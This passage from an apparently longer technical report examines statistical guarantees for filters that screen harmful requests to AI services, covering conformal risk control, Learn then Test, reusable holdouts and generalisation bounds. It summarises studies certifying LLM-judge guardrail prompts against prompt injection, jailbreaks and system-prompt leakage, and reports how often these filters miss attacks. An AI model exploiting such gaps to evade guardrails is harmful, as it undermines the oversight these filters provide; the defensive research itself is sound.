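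The provider must also fix the target before looking at the data. If it wants to see how misses and false alarms trade off before deciding, it needs a bound that holds at every threshold at once. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) develops such bounds for losses that only rise or only fall as the threshold increases. Covering every threshold requires a wider margin. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a classical bound of this kind, adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed miss rate at every threshold. With 1,000 harmful requests, that is 3.9 percentage points, so a threshold that misses 38 of them gets a bound of 7.7% instead of 5%.

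### Settings that have no natural order

Prompts do not form a sequence from permissive to cautious. Even thresholds lose their useful order if the loss includes false alarms, because a lower threshold then reduces one cost and raises the other. For such cases, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice as a set of hypothesis tests:

1. List N settings, and for each one state the hypothesis that its expected loss exceeds the target.
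2. Compute a p-value for each hypothesis from the calibration set. If the hypothesis is true, the p-value has at most a 5% chance of being 5% or lower, and likewise for every other level.
3. Certify the settings with p-values low enough to survive a correction for multiple tests. With Bonferroni, the cut-off is δ/N.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified setting meets the target, so the provider can pick any of them and can use the same data to find the one with the fewest false alarms. The method can also require each setting to meet several limits at once, such as limits on expected miss cost and false alarms.

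The p-values require a known maximum loss. If the filter misses nothing in n harmful requests, the p-value for a cost target is (1 − target/C_max)ⁿ, which gives the zero-miss formula again. For losses without a maximum, Angelopoulos and colleagues offer p-values based on the central limit theorem, but these would fail in the running example the same way the usual error bar does.

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when neighbouring settings behave alike. If the provider can guess in advance which settings are safest, it can use fixed-sequence testing instead. It tests the settings from the expected safest to the least safe, each at the full level δ, and stops at the first one that fails. A false certificate is possible only if the first unsafe setting in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The order may come from experience or separate data but not from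 the calibration set. A bad order doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but the search may stop before it reaches a useful setting.

### Certifying the prompt of a language-model filter

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to a filter made from a general-purpose language model. The model is given a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions for when to answer BLOCK and when to answer ALLOW. Many commercial models return no probability with their answer, so the provider has no threshold to adjust and has to search for a better prompt. The goal is to pass as many harmless inputs as possible while keeping the miss rate at or below α with 90% confidence.

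The simpler of their two methods, CPS, follows *Learn then Test*. An automatic prompt optimiser writes 20 prompts from training data. CPS then uses separate certification data to compute a Clopper–Pearson bound on each prompt's miss rate, allowing each bound a 0.5% chance of error (10% divided by 20). Among the prompts with a bound no higher than α, it picks the one that passes the most harmless inputs. With α at 10% and the 149 harmful certification examples in the smallest prompt-injection dataset, a single fixed prompt could miss up to nine and still qualify, while each of 20 candidates could miss no more than five.

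CPS cannot certify anything if all 20 prompts miss too much, which can easily happen because the optimiser aims for average accuracy. The other method, CRISP, searches for up to 20 rounds and writes up to two new prompts in each. One rewrite loosens a certified prompt so that it passes more harmless inputs, and the other tightens an uncertified prompt so that it misses fewer harmful ones. The examples in the rewriting instructions all come from the training data, but the certification data influence which prompts CRISP rewrites and therefore which prompts come next. The final list may contain 41 prompts, and dividing δ by 41 would not be valid because the list did not exist in advance.

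#### The reusable holdout

CRISP uses a reusable holdout, a technique for asking one dataset many questions without learning its peculiarities. The version it adapts is called Guess-and-Check, and it handles each new prompt as follows:

1. Compute an upper bound on the miss rate from the training data. If this exceeds α, the prompt stays uncertified, and CRISP leaves the certification data untouched.
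2. Otherwise, compute the same bound from the certification data. If the training bound is the higher of the two, release the training bound. The search then learns only that the check succeeded.
3. If the training bound is not higher, count a failure and release the miss rate on the certification data, rounded down to a coarse grid, plus a margin. If no valid grid remains, stop the search.

Because each check has a limited number of possible outcomes, one could in principle list every path the search might take before seeing the certification data. The data determine only which path the search follows. Jawad and colleagues divide δ among all the checks on all these paths, so the proof is a Bonferroni argument over a tree of possible prompts.

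After i checks and f failures, the error probability for the next check is

δ · c(i) · c(f) / ν, with c(j) = 6/(π²(j + 1)²),

where ν is a count that limits how many different histories could have led to this point. It equals 1 as long as no check has failed. With δ = 10%, the first check then gets 3.7%, the second 0.9% and the third 0.4%. From the third check on, CRISP therefore demands stronger evidence for each prompt than CPS does. Any advantage has to come from writing better prompts.

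#### What the experiments found

The experiments used four datasets. BIPIA contains prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document. Deepset contains injections and jailbreaks that a user types directly. The other two contain assistant replies that may leak a confidential system prompt or private information. The table gives the results for prompt injection on test data that neither method had used. Each cell gives the miss rate, then the share of harmless inputs passed.

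| Model and dataset | Method | Limit 10% | Limit 20% | Limit 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, BIPIA | CPS | 6%, 84% | 12%, 86% | 25%, 88% |
| | CRISP | 2%, 58% | 11%, 86% | 20%, 86% |
| GPT-4o mini, Deepset | CPS | none | 5%, 97% | 16%, 96% |
| | CRISP | 2%, 83% | 13%, 95% | 11%, 96% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, BIPIA | CPS | none | none | 17%, 86% |
| | CRISP | 1%, 78% | 14%, 85% | 18%, 89% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Deepset | CPS | none | 9%, 99% | 15%, 100% |
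| | CRISP | 4%, 94% | 5%, 99% | 9%, 100% |

Every certified prompt met its limit. CPS certified nothing in four of the 12 settings, while CRISP always found a prompt. On the two datasets of assistant replies, which the study tested only with a limit of 30%, the certified prompts missed between 8% and 22%. The unoptimised starting prompt missed 60% of the BIPIA attacks with GPT-4o mini.

Because CRISP is more conservative, its prompt blocked 42% of harmless inputs with GPT-4o mini on BIPIA at a limit of 10%, compared with 16% for the CPS prompt. In a separate run on BIPIA with a limit of 20%, most of the benefit of searching came early. The starting prompt failed, one rewrite produced a certified prompt that passed 50% of harmless inputs, and ten rounds raised this to 83%. Thirty more rounds didn't change the chosen prompt.

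A single test per setting is little evidence of whether a 90% confidence level holds, so Jawad and colleagues repeated CRISP on 50 random splits of BIPIA at each of two limits. CRISP certified a prompt in 99 of the 100 runs, and all 99 met their limit on the test data. The average miss rate was 9% with a limit of 20%, and 15% with a limit of 30%, so the bounds were quite loose. But all the splits came from the same pool of examples, so they don't show how the prompts would perform on different traffic. The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who try repeatedly.

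The study's main limitation for a provider concerned about cost is that it counts all misses equally. In the running example, serious and extreme requests together make up exactly 10% of harmful requests. A filter could miss all of them, block every minor request and still meet a 10% limit. Its expected cost would be 1,099 per harmful request, compared with 1,108 for no filter.

The same method works with a separate limit for each tier. To keep the extreme tier's contribution to expected cost at or below 20, the filter may miss at most 2% of extreme requests. If the prompt was chosen as the best of 20, showing this with 95% confidence requires 297 extreme requests without a miss, and more if δ is divided further to cover the other tiers.

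### A guarantee that holds only on average

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee and needs less data. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction, a method that uses a model to produce a set of possible answers containing the right one with a chosen probability. Like the method of Bates and colleagues, conformal risk control chooses a threshold and requires a loss that never rises as the threshold falls.

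Costs fit into it easily. Let the loss of a harmful request be its miss cost if its score is below the threshold, and zero otherwise. With n harmful requests in the calibration set, the provider uses the highest threshold that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × (average miss cost in the calibration set) + C_max/(n + 1) ≤ target.

The second term adds one imaginary request that the filter misses at the maximum cost. It stands in for the next real request, whose cost is unknown. If the calibration requests and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, the next request is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Its expected cost is then at most the average over the calibration requests and the imaginary one, which the condition keeps at or below the target. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

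In the running example, a target of 20 requires 1,000,000/(n + 1) to be at most 20, so the provider needs at least 49,999 harmful requests, or 50 days of harmful traffic, even if the filter misses none of them. With fewer, no ordinary threshold satisfies the condition, and the method blocks every request. With 1,000 harmful requests, the lowest achievable target is 999, barely below the cost of having no filter.

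Filter A misses some harmful requests. If its average cost in the calibration set equalled its true cost of 12.43, the provider would need about 132,000 harmful requests in that set to keep the filter's current threshold with a target cost of 20.

#### What "on average" leaves open

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee averages over both the next request and the calibration set. A provider usually has only one calibration set, so the threshold from that set may do worse than the target.

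Suppose extreme requests get the lowest scores of any harmful requests, and the provider calibrates with 49,999 harmful requests and a target expected cost of 20. It must then set the threshold at the lowest score in the calibration set. Over many calibration sets, the expected cost averages 20, as guaranteed, but it exceeds 20 in 37% of them and 60 in 5%. To have 95% confidence that the expected cost is at most 20, the provider needs about 150,000 harmful requests.

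Ordinary losses vary less but still often exceed the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated an image model to miss at most 10% of the pixels showing a gut polyp, on average over images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 calibration images, the miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%, although the limited number of test images accounts for part of the spread.

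An average guarantee makes sense for a provider that recalibrates every month and cares about total cost over many months, but it is much less reassuring for a single release.

The table compares the smallest numbers of harmful requests that each method needs, if the filter blocks all of them.

| Method | What the provider can choose | Guarantee | Miss rate of at most 1% | Expected cost of at most 20 |
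|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman–Pearson | Threshold | 95% confidence | 299 | Not covered |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | Threshold | 95% confidence | 299 | 150,000 |
| *Learn then Test*, fixed sequence | Any listed setting | 95% confidence | 299 | 150,000 |
| *Learn then Test*, Bonferroni | One of 20 settings | 95% confidence | 597 | 300,000 |
| Conformal risk control | Threshold | On average | 99 | 49,999 |

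#### Adding the cost of false alarms

Conformal risk control can fail if the loss sometimes rises as the threshold falls. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct cases in which the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. Total cost can rise this way because a lower threshold causes more false alarms.

One repair replaces each request's loss at a threshold with its largest loss at that threshold or any more cautious one. The most cautious threshold blocks everything, so this repair counts every harmless request as a false alarm at every threshold, which hides how false alarms differ between thresholds. The adjusted cost is therefore at least 0.999 per request, close to the 1.108 per request with no filter. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with one that adjusts only the average loss. The second repair gives a lower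 curve, but it omits the finite-sample correction and still includes the cost of blocking everything.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) traces the original guarantee to stability, which roughly means that adding one calibration example hardly changes the loss of the chosen setting. Stability is automatic for losses that never rise as the filter becomes more cautious. For total cost, the provider would have to prove stability separately, which is difficult when a single extreme request can move the threshold a long way. It is simpler to control the miss cost and measure false alarms separately, or to use *Learn then Test*.

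### When no setting qualifies

A method may certify nothing because the filter is too weak or because the calibration set is too small. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies the first problem for language models that extract data, answer questions or classify text and may decline to answer. If the average loss without declining is μ and the target α is lower, any valid method must decline at least

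(μ − α)/(M − α)

of the inputs, where M is the largest possible loss. For example, a model with an average loss of 24% and a target of 10% must decline at least 15.6% of inputs, however good the statistical method.

Better bounds helped only somewhat. Of 716 configurations of models, datasets and confidence scores, Kotte certified 51 at strict targets with Hoeffding's inequality, 72 with empirical Bernstein and 80 with betting. Most of the models made too many errors to be certified with any bound unless they abstained heavily.

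For a harmful-request filter, the size of the calibration set is the tighter constraint. The target of 20 per harmful request equals 0.02 per request overall. A perfect filter could meet this target by blocking about 89 requests in a million: the extreme one and most of the serious ones. But the provider cannot certify even this filter with a random sample of fewer than 49,999 harmful requests, because the term C_max/(n + 1) alone would exceed the target.

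### Separate limits for rare kinds of harm

Besides saving test requests, separate limits for each tier keep good results on common requests from hiding failures on rare ones. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for AI agents that act through tool calls, such as sending an email or making a payment. A call has several fields, and an attacker who changes the recipient does more damage than one who changes the body text. The study gives each kind of field its own threshold and limit on violations, which are fields that an attack has altered and the filter lets through.

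If a kind of field makes up a share p of all fields, an overall limit of α allows a violation rate of up to α/p in that kind. Fields that determine where an action goes were about 12% of the total, so an overall limit of 1% allows a violation rate of about 8% among them. In one benchmark, a filter with an overall limit of 10% had a total violation rate of 2.9%, yet it let through every attacked field of this kind. In the running example, extreme requests are 0.1% of harmful requests, so a filter could miss all of them and still meet an overall limit of 1% on the miss rate.

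With conformal risk control, the lowest limit for a group of n examples is 1/(n + 1), so 49 extreme requests without a miss limit the extreme tier's contribution to 20 on average. A random sample of 49,999 harmful requests contains about 50 extreme ones, so random and separate sampling use almost the same evidence about extreme harm. If the tier shares are known, separate sampling avoids collecting the other 49,950. Rahman and colleagues also give a version that uses Clopper–Pearson bounds and divides δ among the groups, so that all the limits are met together with probability 1 − δ. For the extreme tier alone, 95% confidence requires 149 requests instead of 49.

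Stricter control made the agents less useful. In replays of recorded tasks, when the system rejected every flagged call, agents completed 9.9% of tasks with separate limits and 27.4% with an overall limit. When the system instead restored flagged fields to trusted values, they completed 25.2% and 35.0%, respectively.

Some groups were too small to have their own limit. Each calibration set contained at most 22 password-like credentials, far too few for a 1% limit, so Rahman and colleagues pooled them with other high-risk fields. They note that the resulting certificate applies to the pool as a whole, not to credentials specifically. A provider that pooled extreme requests with serious ones would face the same problem. Extreme requests would make up 1% of the pool, so a filter could miss all of them and still meet a 1% limit.

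## What do generalisation bounds from learning theory say about the trained filter?

Training a filter can involve a much larger search than choosing among 20 prompts, because it can mean adjusting millions of numerical weights until the filter makes few mistakes on its training data. If that data includes 100,000 random harmful requests, about 100 are extreme, and a large neural network can memorise all 100. It then misses no extreme requests in training, whatever its miss rate on new ones. A provider would normally test the finished filter on separate data. A generalisation bound instead lets the provider calculate an upper limit on the filter's expected cost from the training data alone.

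Generalisation bounds usually rely on uniform convergence, which means they limit the largest gap between average training cost and expected cost across all the filters that training could have produced.

### Counting the filters that training could produce

Suppose training can produce K different filters. The Bonferroni correction divides δ among them, and Hoeffding's inequality then gives, for all K filters at once,

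μ ≤ Z̄ + C_max · √( (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Here μ is a filter's expected cost per harmful request, and Z̄ is its average cost on n random harmful requests in the training data.

Computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits, so K is finite for any real filter, but it can be very large. Consider a linear filter that multiplies 1,000 numerical features of a request by one weight each, adds a constant, and blocks the request if the total is positive. If each of these 1,001 numbers (the weights and the constant) is stored in 16 bits, ln K is about 11,100. For a neural network with 100 million 16-bit weights, ln K is about 1.1 billion.

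If the filter misses none of the harmful training requests, the provider can bound its miss rate at 1% once

n ≥ (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / (−ln 0.99).

At 95% confidence, that takes 1.1 million harmful requests for the linear filter and 110 billion for the network. Testing either filter on separate data takes 299 harmful requests.

Prompts give tighter bounds because they are short. A fixed language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 100,000²⁰⁰ possible prompts of 200 tokens, so ln K is about 2,300, and a 1% bound requires about 230,000 harmful requests without a miss. The bound covers every possible prompt of that length, so the provider may read the missed requests and rewrite the prompt as often as it likes, which a Bonferroni correction over a list of 20 prompts doesn't allow.

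### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Many different weight settings can block exactly the same requests in a given sample. The growth function counts only the distinct patterns of blocked and passed requests. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri define it as the largest number of different ways the class can classify n examples. The VC dimension V is the largest n for which the class can produce all 2ⁿ patterns. When n exceeds V, the growth function is at most (en/V)^V, where e is about 2.718, so its logarithm grows slowly with n. For the linear filter, V is 1,001.

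The proof of the VC bound reduces an infinite class to a finite number of patterns in three steps:

1. Imagine a second sample of n requests. If a filter's true miss rate is far above its training miss rate, the second sample has a chance of more than 1/4 of showing at least the true rate.
2. The chance of a large gap between training and truth is therefore at most four times the chance of a large gap between the two samples.
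3. On the 2n requests in both samples, the class can produce at most G(2n) patterns, where G is the growth function. The argument for a finite class then works with G(2n) in place of K.

The 1/4 comes from a fact about the binomial distribution. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri note that earlier publications relied on this fact without proving it. Greenberg and Mohri proved it in 2013.

Writing r for a filter's true miss rate and r̂ for its training miss rate, the probability that any filter in the class has (r − r̂)/√r above ε is at most

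4 · G(2n) · e^(−nε²/4).

Shalizi (2012), in *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, attributes this version to Anthony and Shawe-Taylor, who built on Vapnik's work. Dividing by √r makes the bound stricter for filters with few misses. If a filter has no misses in training, its true miss rate is at most 4 · (ln G(2n) + ln(4/δ))/n. Bounding the linear filter's miss rate at 1% this way takes about 4 million harmful requests. That is more than the 1.1 million from simple counting, because the proof is loose, but the figure doesn't depend on how precisely the computer stores the weights.

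Rademacher complexity measures flexibility on the actual distribution instead of in the worst case. Give each training request a random sign, plus or minus, and look for the filter whose costs line up best with the signs. The complexity is the average, over many random signs and samples, of the best match:

Rad = E[ max over filters of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ · zᵢ ],

where σᵢ is the random sign and zᵢ is the filter's cost on request i. With probability at least 1 − δ, every filter in the class then satisfies

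μ ≤ Z̄ + 2 · Rad + C_max · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Suppose a network is flexible enough to produce any pattern of misses on the training requests. The best match then passes every request with a plus sign and blocks the rest, so on average it incurs half the total miss cost. Doubling this gives 1,108 in the running example, which is the expected cost of having no filter. Learning theorists call this bound vacuous because it would be true without any training data.

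### Where the costs enter

C_max appears in the last term of the Rademacher bound and multiplies the whole margin in the finite-class bound. Even if the complexity were zero, a margin of 10 would require the same 15 billion harmful requests as Hoeffding's inequality does for a single filter. The complexity term often contains C_max too, because proofs commonly go on to replace every cost with the maximum.

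The provider can avoid this problem by training on harmful requests kept by rejection sampling. By the cost-weighting identity, any bound on the ordinary miss rate then becomes a bound on the cost-weighted miss rate. But *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) points out that rejection sampling takes M draws on average to keep one example, where M is the largest weight. In the running example, M is C_max/E[C], or about 903, so keeping the 4 million requests the linear filter needs requires drawing 3.6 billion harmful requests.

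#### Keeping every example and weighting it

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri study learning from a sample that follows one distribution, Q, when the aim is to do well on another, P. Each example gets an importance weight w, its probability under P divided by its probability under Q. For a filter, Q can be ordinary harmful traffic and P the cost-weighted version of it. The weight of a request is then its miss cost divided by the mean miss cost, and the expected loss under P is the cost-weighted miss rate. For a finite class of K filters, their theorem becomes

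R ≤ R̂ + 2M · (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / (3n) + √( 2 · d₂ · (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / n ),

where R is the cost-weighted miss rate, R̂ is its weighted estimate from the training data, and d₂ is the average squared weight under Q. The range M is now divided by n, while the spread of the weights determines the larger term. The theorem treats the weights as known, so the provider needs the cost of each training request and the mean cost of all harmful requests.

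In the example, d₂ is about 815, nearly as large as M. The theorem has a sharper version for a single filter, which extends to a finite class in the same way. This version replaces d₂ with a quantity that falls as the filter's cost-weighted miss rate falls. At one end of the range this version allows, the quantity is at most M · R, or about 10 for a filter as good as A.

| What limits the spread of the costs | One fixed filter | Any linear filter with 16-bit weights |
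|---|---|---|
| Range only | 15 billion | 56 trillion |
| Average squared weight, d₂ | 60 million | 220 billion |
| Range and the filter's own miss rate | 1.7 million | 6.4 billion |

The table gives the number of harmful requests needed for a margin of 10 in expected cost at 95% confidence, assuming that the filter's training cost equals filter A's true cost. Better use of the spread lowers the number for a linear filter almost 9,000-fold, to 6.4 billion, but collecting that many would still take about 17,500 years.

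A margin that is the same for every filter can't be much smaller than the one based on d₂. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri prove that if the class contains a filter that is always wrong (here, one that passes every harmful request), the largest gap in the class is at least √((d₂ − 1)/(4n)) with some small fixed probability. With a million harmful requests, that is a gap of about 16 in expected cost. By the normal approximation, the always-wrong filter alone has a gap at least that large about 62% of the time.

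#### Weights without a maximum

Shalizi describes the assumption of bounded weights as "so incredibly restrictive as to be useless". His example is two normal distributions with the same variance and means 0.05 standard deviations apart, which are almost indistinguishable but still produce weights with no upper limit. For a filter, unbounded weights mean that the cost of a miss has no maximum.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri therefore prove another bound that needs only a finite d₂:

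R ≤ R̂ + 2^(5/4) · √d₂ · ( (p · ln(2en/p) + ln(4/δ)) / n )^(3/8).

Here p is the pseudo-dimension, a version of the VC dimension for numerical losses. Because the exponent is 3/8 rather than 1/2, halving the margin takes more than six times as many examples, not four times as many. For the linear filter and a margin of 10, the formula requires about 600 trillion harmful requests. The provider must also know a limit on d₂, which is as hard to justify as a limit on the variance of the costs.

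Cortes, Mansour and Mohri also show by simulation that large weights can make training itself fail. They trained classifiers to separate points inside a circle from points outside it, using training points from a different distribution than the test points. When the training points were spread 75% as widely as the test points, the error fell quickly as the sample grew. When they were spread only 30% as widely, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training points. The average squared weight is finite only if the training points are spread more than about 71% as widely as the test points. Below that, a few training points with huge weights can decide which classifier looks best. A filter trained on traffic with a handful of extreme requests faces a similar problem, even though its average squared weight is finite.

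### PAC-Bayes bounds

The bounds so far treat every filter in a class alike, but the provider may have good reason to expect some filters more than others. It can divide δ unequally, as long as it fixes each filter f's share, P(f), before seeing the training data. The complexity term for that filter is then ln(1/P(f)) instead of ln K. The provider can give larger shares to filters with shorter descriptions, so compressing a filter improves its bound.

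PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to a distribution over filters. The provider fixes a prior distribution P before training, and training produces another distribution, Q. For each request, the service draws a filter at random from Q and follows its decision. For costs between 0 and C_max, one standard form of the bound is

μ_Q ≤ Z̄_Q + C_max · √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln((n + 1)/δ)) / (2n) ),

where μ_Q and Z̄_Q are the expected and training costs averaged over Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far training has moved the distribution away from the prior.

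For a neural network, P can be a normal distribution centred on an existing model's weights, and Q can be one with the same variance σ² centred on the trained weights. The divergence is then the squared distance between the centres, divided by 2σ². It depends on how far training moved the weights and how much random noise the filter can tolerate, but not directly on the number of weights. If the distance is 100σ, the divergence is 5,000, and a filter that misses no harmful requests in training needs about 500,000 of them for a 1% bound on its miss rate. The bound based on counting the settings of 100 million weights needs 110 billion.

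The bound holds only if the existing model was not trained on the harmful requests that the provider uses to compute it. The bound applies to the randomised filter, so a provider that deploys only the central setting of the weights needs a further argument to extend the guarantee to that filter.

Researchers have used compression to get non-vacuous bounds even for large language models. Those bounds apply to the loss in predicting the next token, not to the miss rate of a filter built on the model.

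#### Unequal costs

Scaling the bound by C_max is the crudest way to include costs. The provider can also apply the bound separately to harmful and harmless requests, with half of δ for each. This limits the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, which the provider can then weight by any class-level costs. If costs vary between requests, it can use rejection sampling. With a divergence of 5,000, a 1% bound on the cost-weighted miss rate requires about 450 million harmful requests.

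Separate bounds for each tier are less helpful when computed from the training data than from a test, because the same divergence enters the bound for every tier, however few examples the tier has. To bound the miss rate on extreme requests at 2%, the provider needs about 250,000 extreme requests in the training data, all blocked by the filter, compared with 203 in a separate test.

### Margin bounds

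A classifier's margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A filter that barely blocks a harmful request has a small positive margin on that request. Margin bounds use a loss that is 1 if the margin is zero or less, 0 if it is at least ρ, and falls linearly in between, so they count such a decision as partly wrong. This stricter loss allows the bound's complexity term to depend on the size of the weights instead of their number.

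Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions*, prove a margin bound that allows any cost c(x, y) up to a fixed maximum. The cost may therefore vary by example as well as by class. But it can depend only on the text and the label, so two harmful requests with the same text must have the same miss cost.

The printed bound leaves out two factors. The proof assumes that the loss is at most 1, although the costs may be larger, and its last step drops a division by ρ. With both restored, the bound for a filter with two classes is

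μ ≤ average margin cost + (8 · C_max / ρ) · Rad(H) + C_max · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where Rad(H) is the Rademacher complexity of the filter's scores. For many kinds of model, it is at most √2 · BX/√n, where B limits the size of the weights and X the size of the features. If BX is 10 and ρ is 1, a margin of error of 10 in expected cost takes about 130 trillion harmful requests, even for a network with few effective parameters.

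The paper proves a general bound but mainly concerns a narrower case, the balanced loss, which weights each mistake by one over the frequency of the true class. For a filter, this loss is the miss rate plus the false-alarm rate, so missing a request for an insulting limerick counts as much as missing one for a weapon design. The two families of training losses the paper proposes, and their guarantees, therefore cover only costs that vary by class.

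### What minimising the training loss achieves

Training rarely minimises the cost of mistakes directly, because that cost jumps when a score crosses the threshold, which makes it hard to optimise. Most methods minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. A common choice is the hinge loss. With y = 1 for harmful requests, y = −1 for harmless ones and a score f(x) that is positive when the filter blocks, the cost-weighted hinge loss is

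c · max(0, 1 − y · f(x)).

Surrogate regret bounds show whether the substitute leads to the right goal. Regret is the difference between a filter's expected loss and the lowest that any decision function could achieve. Scott proves that for the cost-weighted hinge loss,

R(f) − R* ≤ R_hinge(f) − R*_hinge,

where the asterisk marks the lowest achievable value. If a filter's expected hinge loss is within 5 of the minimum, its expected cost is also within 5 of the minimum. As training drives the expected hinge loss to its minimum, the expected cost reaches its own. This holds for every distribution of requests, including those where the cost remains random given the text.

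Other common surrogates, such as the logistic and exponential losses, also require very large costs to be sufficiently rare for any given text. A known C_max guarantees this, and the cost regret is then at most a constant times the square root of the surrogate regret, once that regret is small. If the costs have no maximum but large ones become rare at a steady rate, the bound is weaker, with an exponent below 1/2 in place of the square root. The constants depend on the distribution, so the provider can't calculate them from the theorem.

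Scott's example is a charity deciding whom to ask for donations by post, when each letter costs 32 cents. The cost of a wrong decision is the difference between 32 cents and what the person would have given, so missing a large donor costs far more than wasting a letter.

These results do not guarantee that a particular filter has a low expected cost. The minimum may be high, as with the ambiguous request discussed earlier, where even the best decision had an expected cost of 0.999. Regret also depends on expected losses under the true distribution, while training provides only average losses on a sample. Scott notes that proving a training method approaches the minimum as data accumulate typically requires a class rich enough to approximate any decision function and a uniform bound on the gap between sample and expected loss. The uniform bound includes all the complexity terms above.

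Cortes, Mohri and Zhong prove regret bounds relative to the best filter in a limited set, for costs that depend only on the class of the example. For one of their losses, a class-weighted logistic loss, the excess balanced loss is at most √(2t/p_min) when the set of filters fits the surrogate perfectly, where t is the excess surrogate loss and p_min is the frequency of the rarest class. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, this bound guarantees an excess balanced loss of at most 0.1 only when t is at most 5 in a million. For their other loss, which shifts the scores according to class frequency, t must be at most 5 in a billion. These are worst-case requirements, and both losses performed similarly in experiments.

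### A lower limit for every training method

A loose bound may reflect a weak proof or a hard problem. Minimax lower bounds separate the two by showing what no training method can beat on every distribution. Kamalaruban and Williamson (2018), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Cost Sensitive Classification*, prove one for costs that depend only on the class. They scale the costs so that a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. With b as the smaller of the two, every method has, on some distribution, an expected regret of at least

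constant · b · min( √(bV/n), bV/(nh) ).

V is again the VC dimension, n is the number of training examples, and h is the smallest distance between the true probability of harm and the threshold above which blocking has the lower expected loss. When many requests lie close to that threshold, h is near zero and the √(bV/n) term applies. When none do, regret can fall faster, in proportion to 1/n. The formula shows that regret does depend on V, as the upper bounds suggest, at least for some distributions.

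The lower bound is less informative about lopsided costs. On the report's scale, where a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs C, the bound for small h is proportional to √(V/((1 + C)n)), so it falls as misses become more costly. The minimum regret may be far above the bound, so this fall doesn't show that learning becomes easier.

Kamalaruban and Williamson leave example-dependent costs for future work. Their bound still applies to any method that handles such costs, because class-level costs are a special case. But it can't be used to measure how much harder the problem becomes when one miss in a thousand has 100,000 times the cost of a typical one.

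### When a generalisation bound is worth using

For a large filter, a separate test needs several orders of magnitude fewer harmful requests than a generalisation bound. The table gives the number of harmful requests needed to show a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, if the filter misses none of them.

| What the bound covers | Miss rate | Cost-weighted miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| One filter, separate test | 299 | 270,000 |
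| Any prompt of 200 tokens | 230,000 | 210 million |
| Fine-tuned network, PAC-Bayes with a divergence of 5,000 | 500,000 | 450 million |
| Linear filter, by counting 16-bit weights | 1.1 million | 1 billion |
| Linear filter, by VC dimension | 4 million | 3.6 billion |
| Network with 100 million 16-bit weights, by counting | 110 billion | 100 trillion |

Generalisation bounds can still help when labels are scarce, because the provider can use every example for both training and the bound, but they help only if the class of filters is small. Suppose the filter makes no misses and the alternative is to hold out half of the harmful requests for a test. The test bound then uses half as many requests, while the generalisation bound uses all of them but adds ln K to ln(1/δ), where K is the number of filters in the class. At 95% confidence, the two bounds are equal when K is 20, or when K is 8,000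 if the provider holds out only a quarter. Above the relevant value of K, the separate test gives the tighter bound, although it leaves fewer examples for training.

The bounds are more useful for designing the training. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong explain that weighting the loss by cost may have little effect on a network that already separates its training data perfectly. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the most common class had 100 times as many examples as the rarest. The average error per class was 61.5% with the ordinary loss and 62.2% with class weights. It fell to about 54% with either of the losses they propose, which adjust the scores or margins of each class. These were image classifiers with class-level costs, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to filters.

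Another option is to reduce the largest weights. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri analyse alternative weights that accept some bias to reduce variance, and warn that capping the weights doesn't always help. A cap of 1,000 would make training more stable but could favour filter B over filter A, for the reason given earlier.

The importance-weighting bound suggests a better remedy, changing the training sample. With random harmful requests, d₂ is 815. If the provider instead draws a third of its harmful training requests from each tier and corrects with weights, d₂ falls to about 2.5. Going by the bound's main term, the provider then needs about 330 times fewer examples for the same margin. A linear filter would still need hundreds of millions of examples for a margin of 10, so the provider can't certify it this way. But the calculation shows that additional extreme requests help training far more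 than additional random ones, provided that they resemble real traffic and the tier shares are known.

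## What if the costs themselves are uncertain or disputed?

Every bound on expected cost so far assumes that the miss costs are correct. The 95% confidence level accounts only for uncertainty from the random draw of test requests. If the true cost of an extreme miss is ten times what the provider assumed, the bound may be far too low, and the test results will not show the error.

### How an error in the costs reaches the bound

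In the running example, a filter's expected cost per harmful request is

μ = 0.9 · m₁ · c₁ + 0.099 · m₂ · c₂ + 0.001 · m₃ · c₃,

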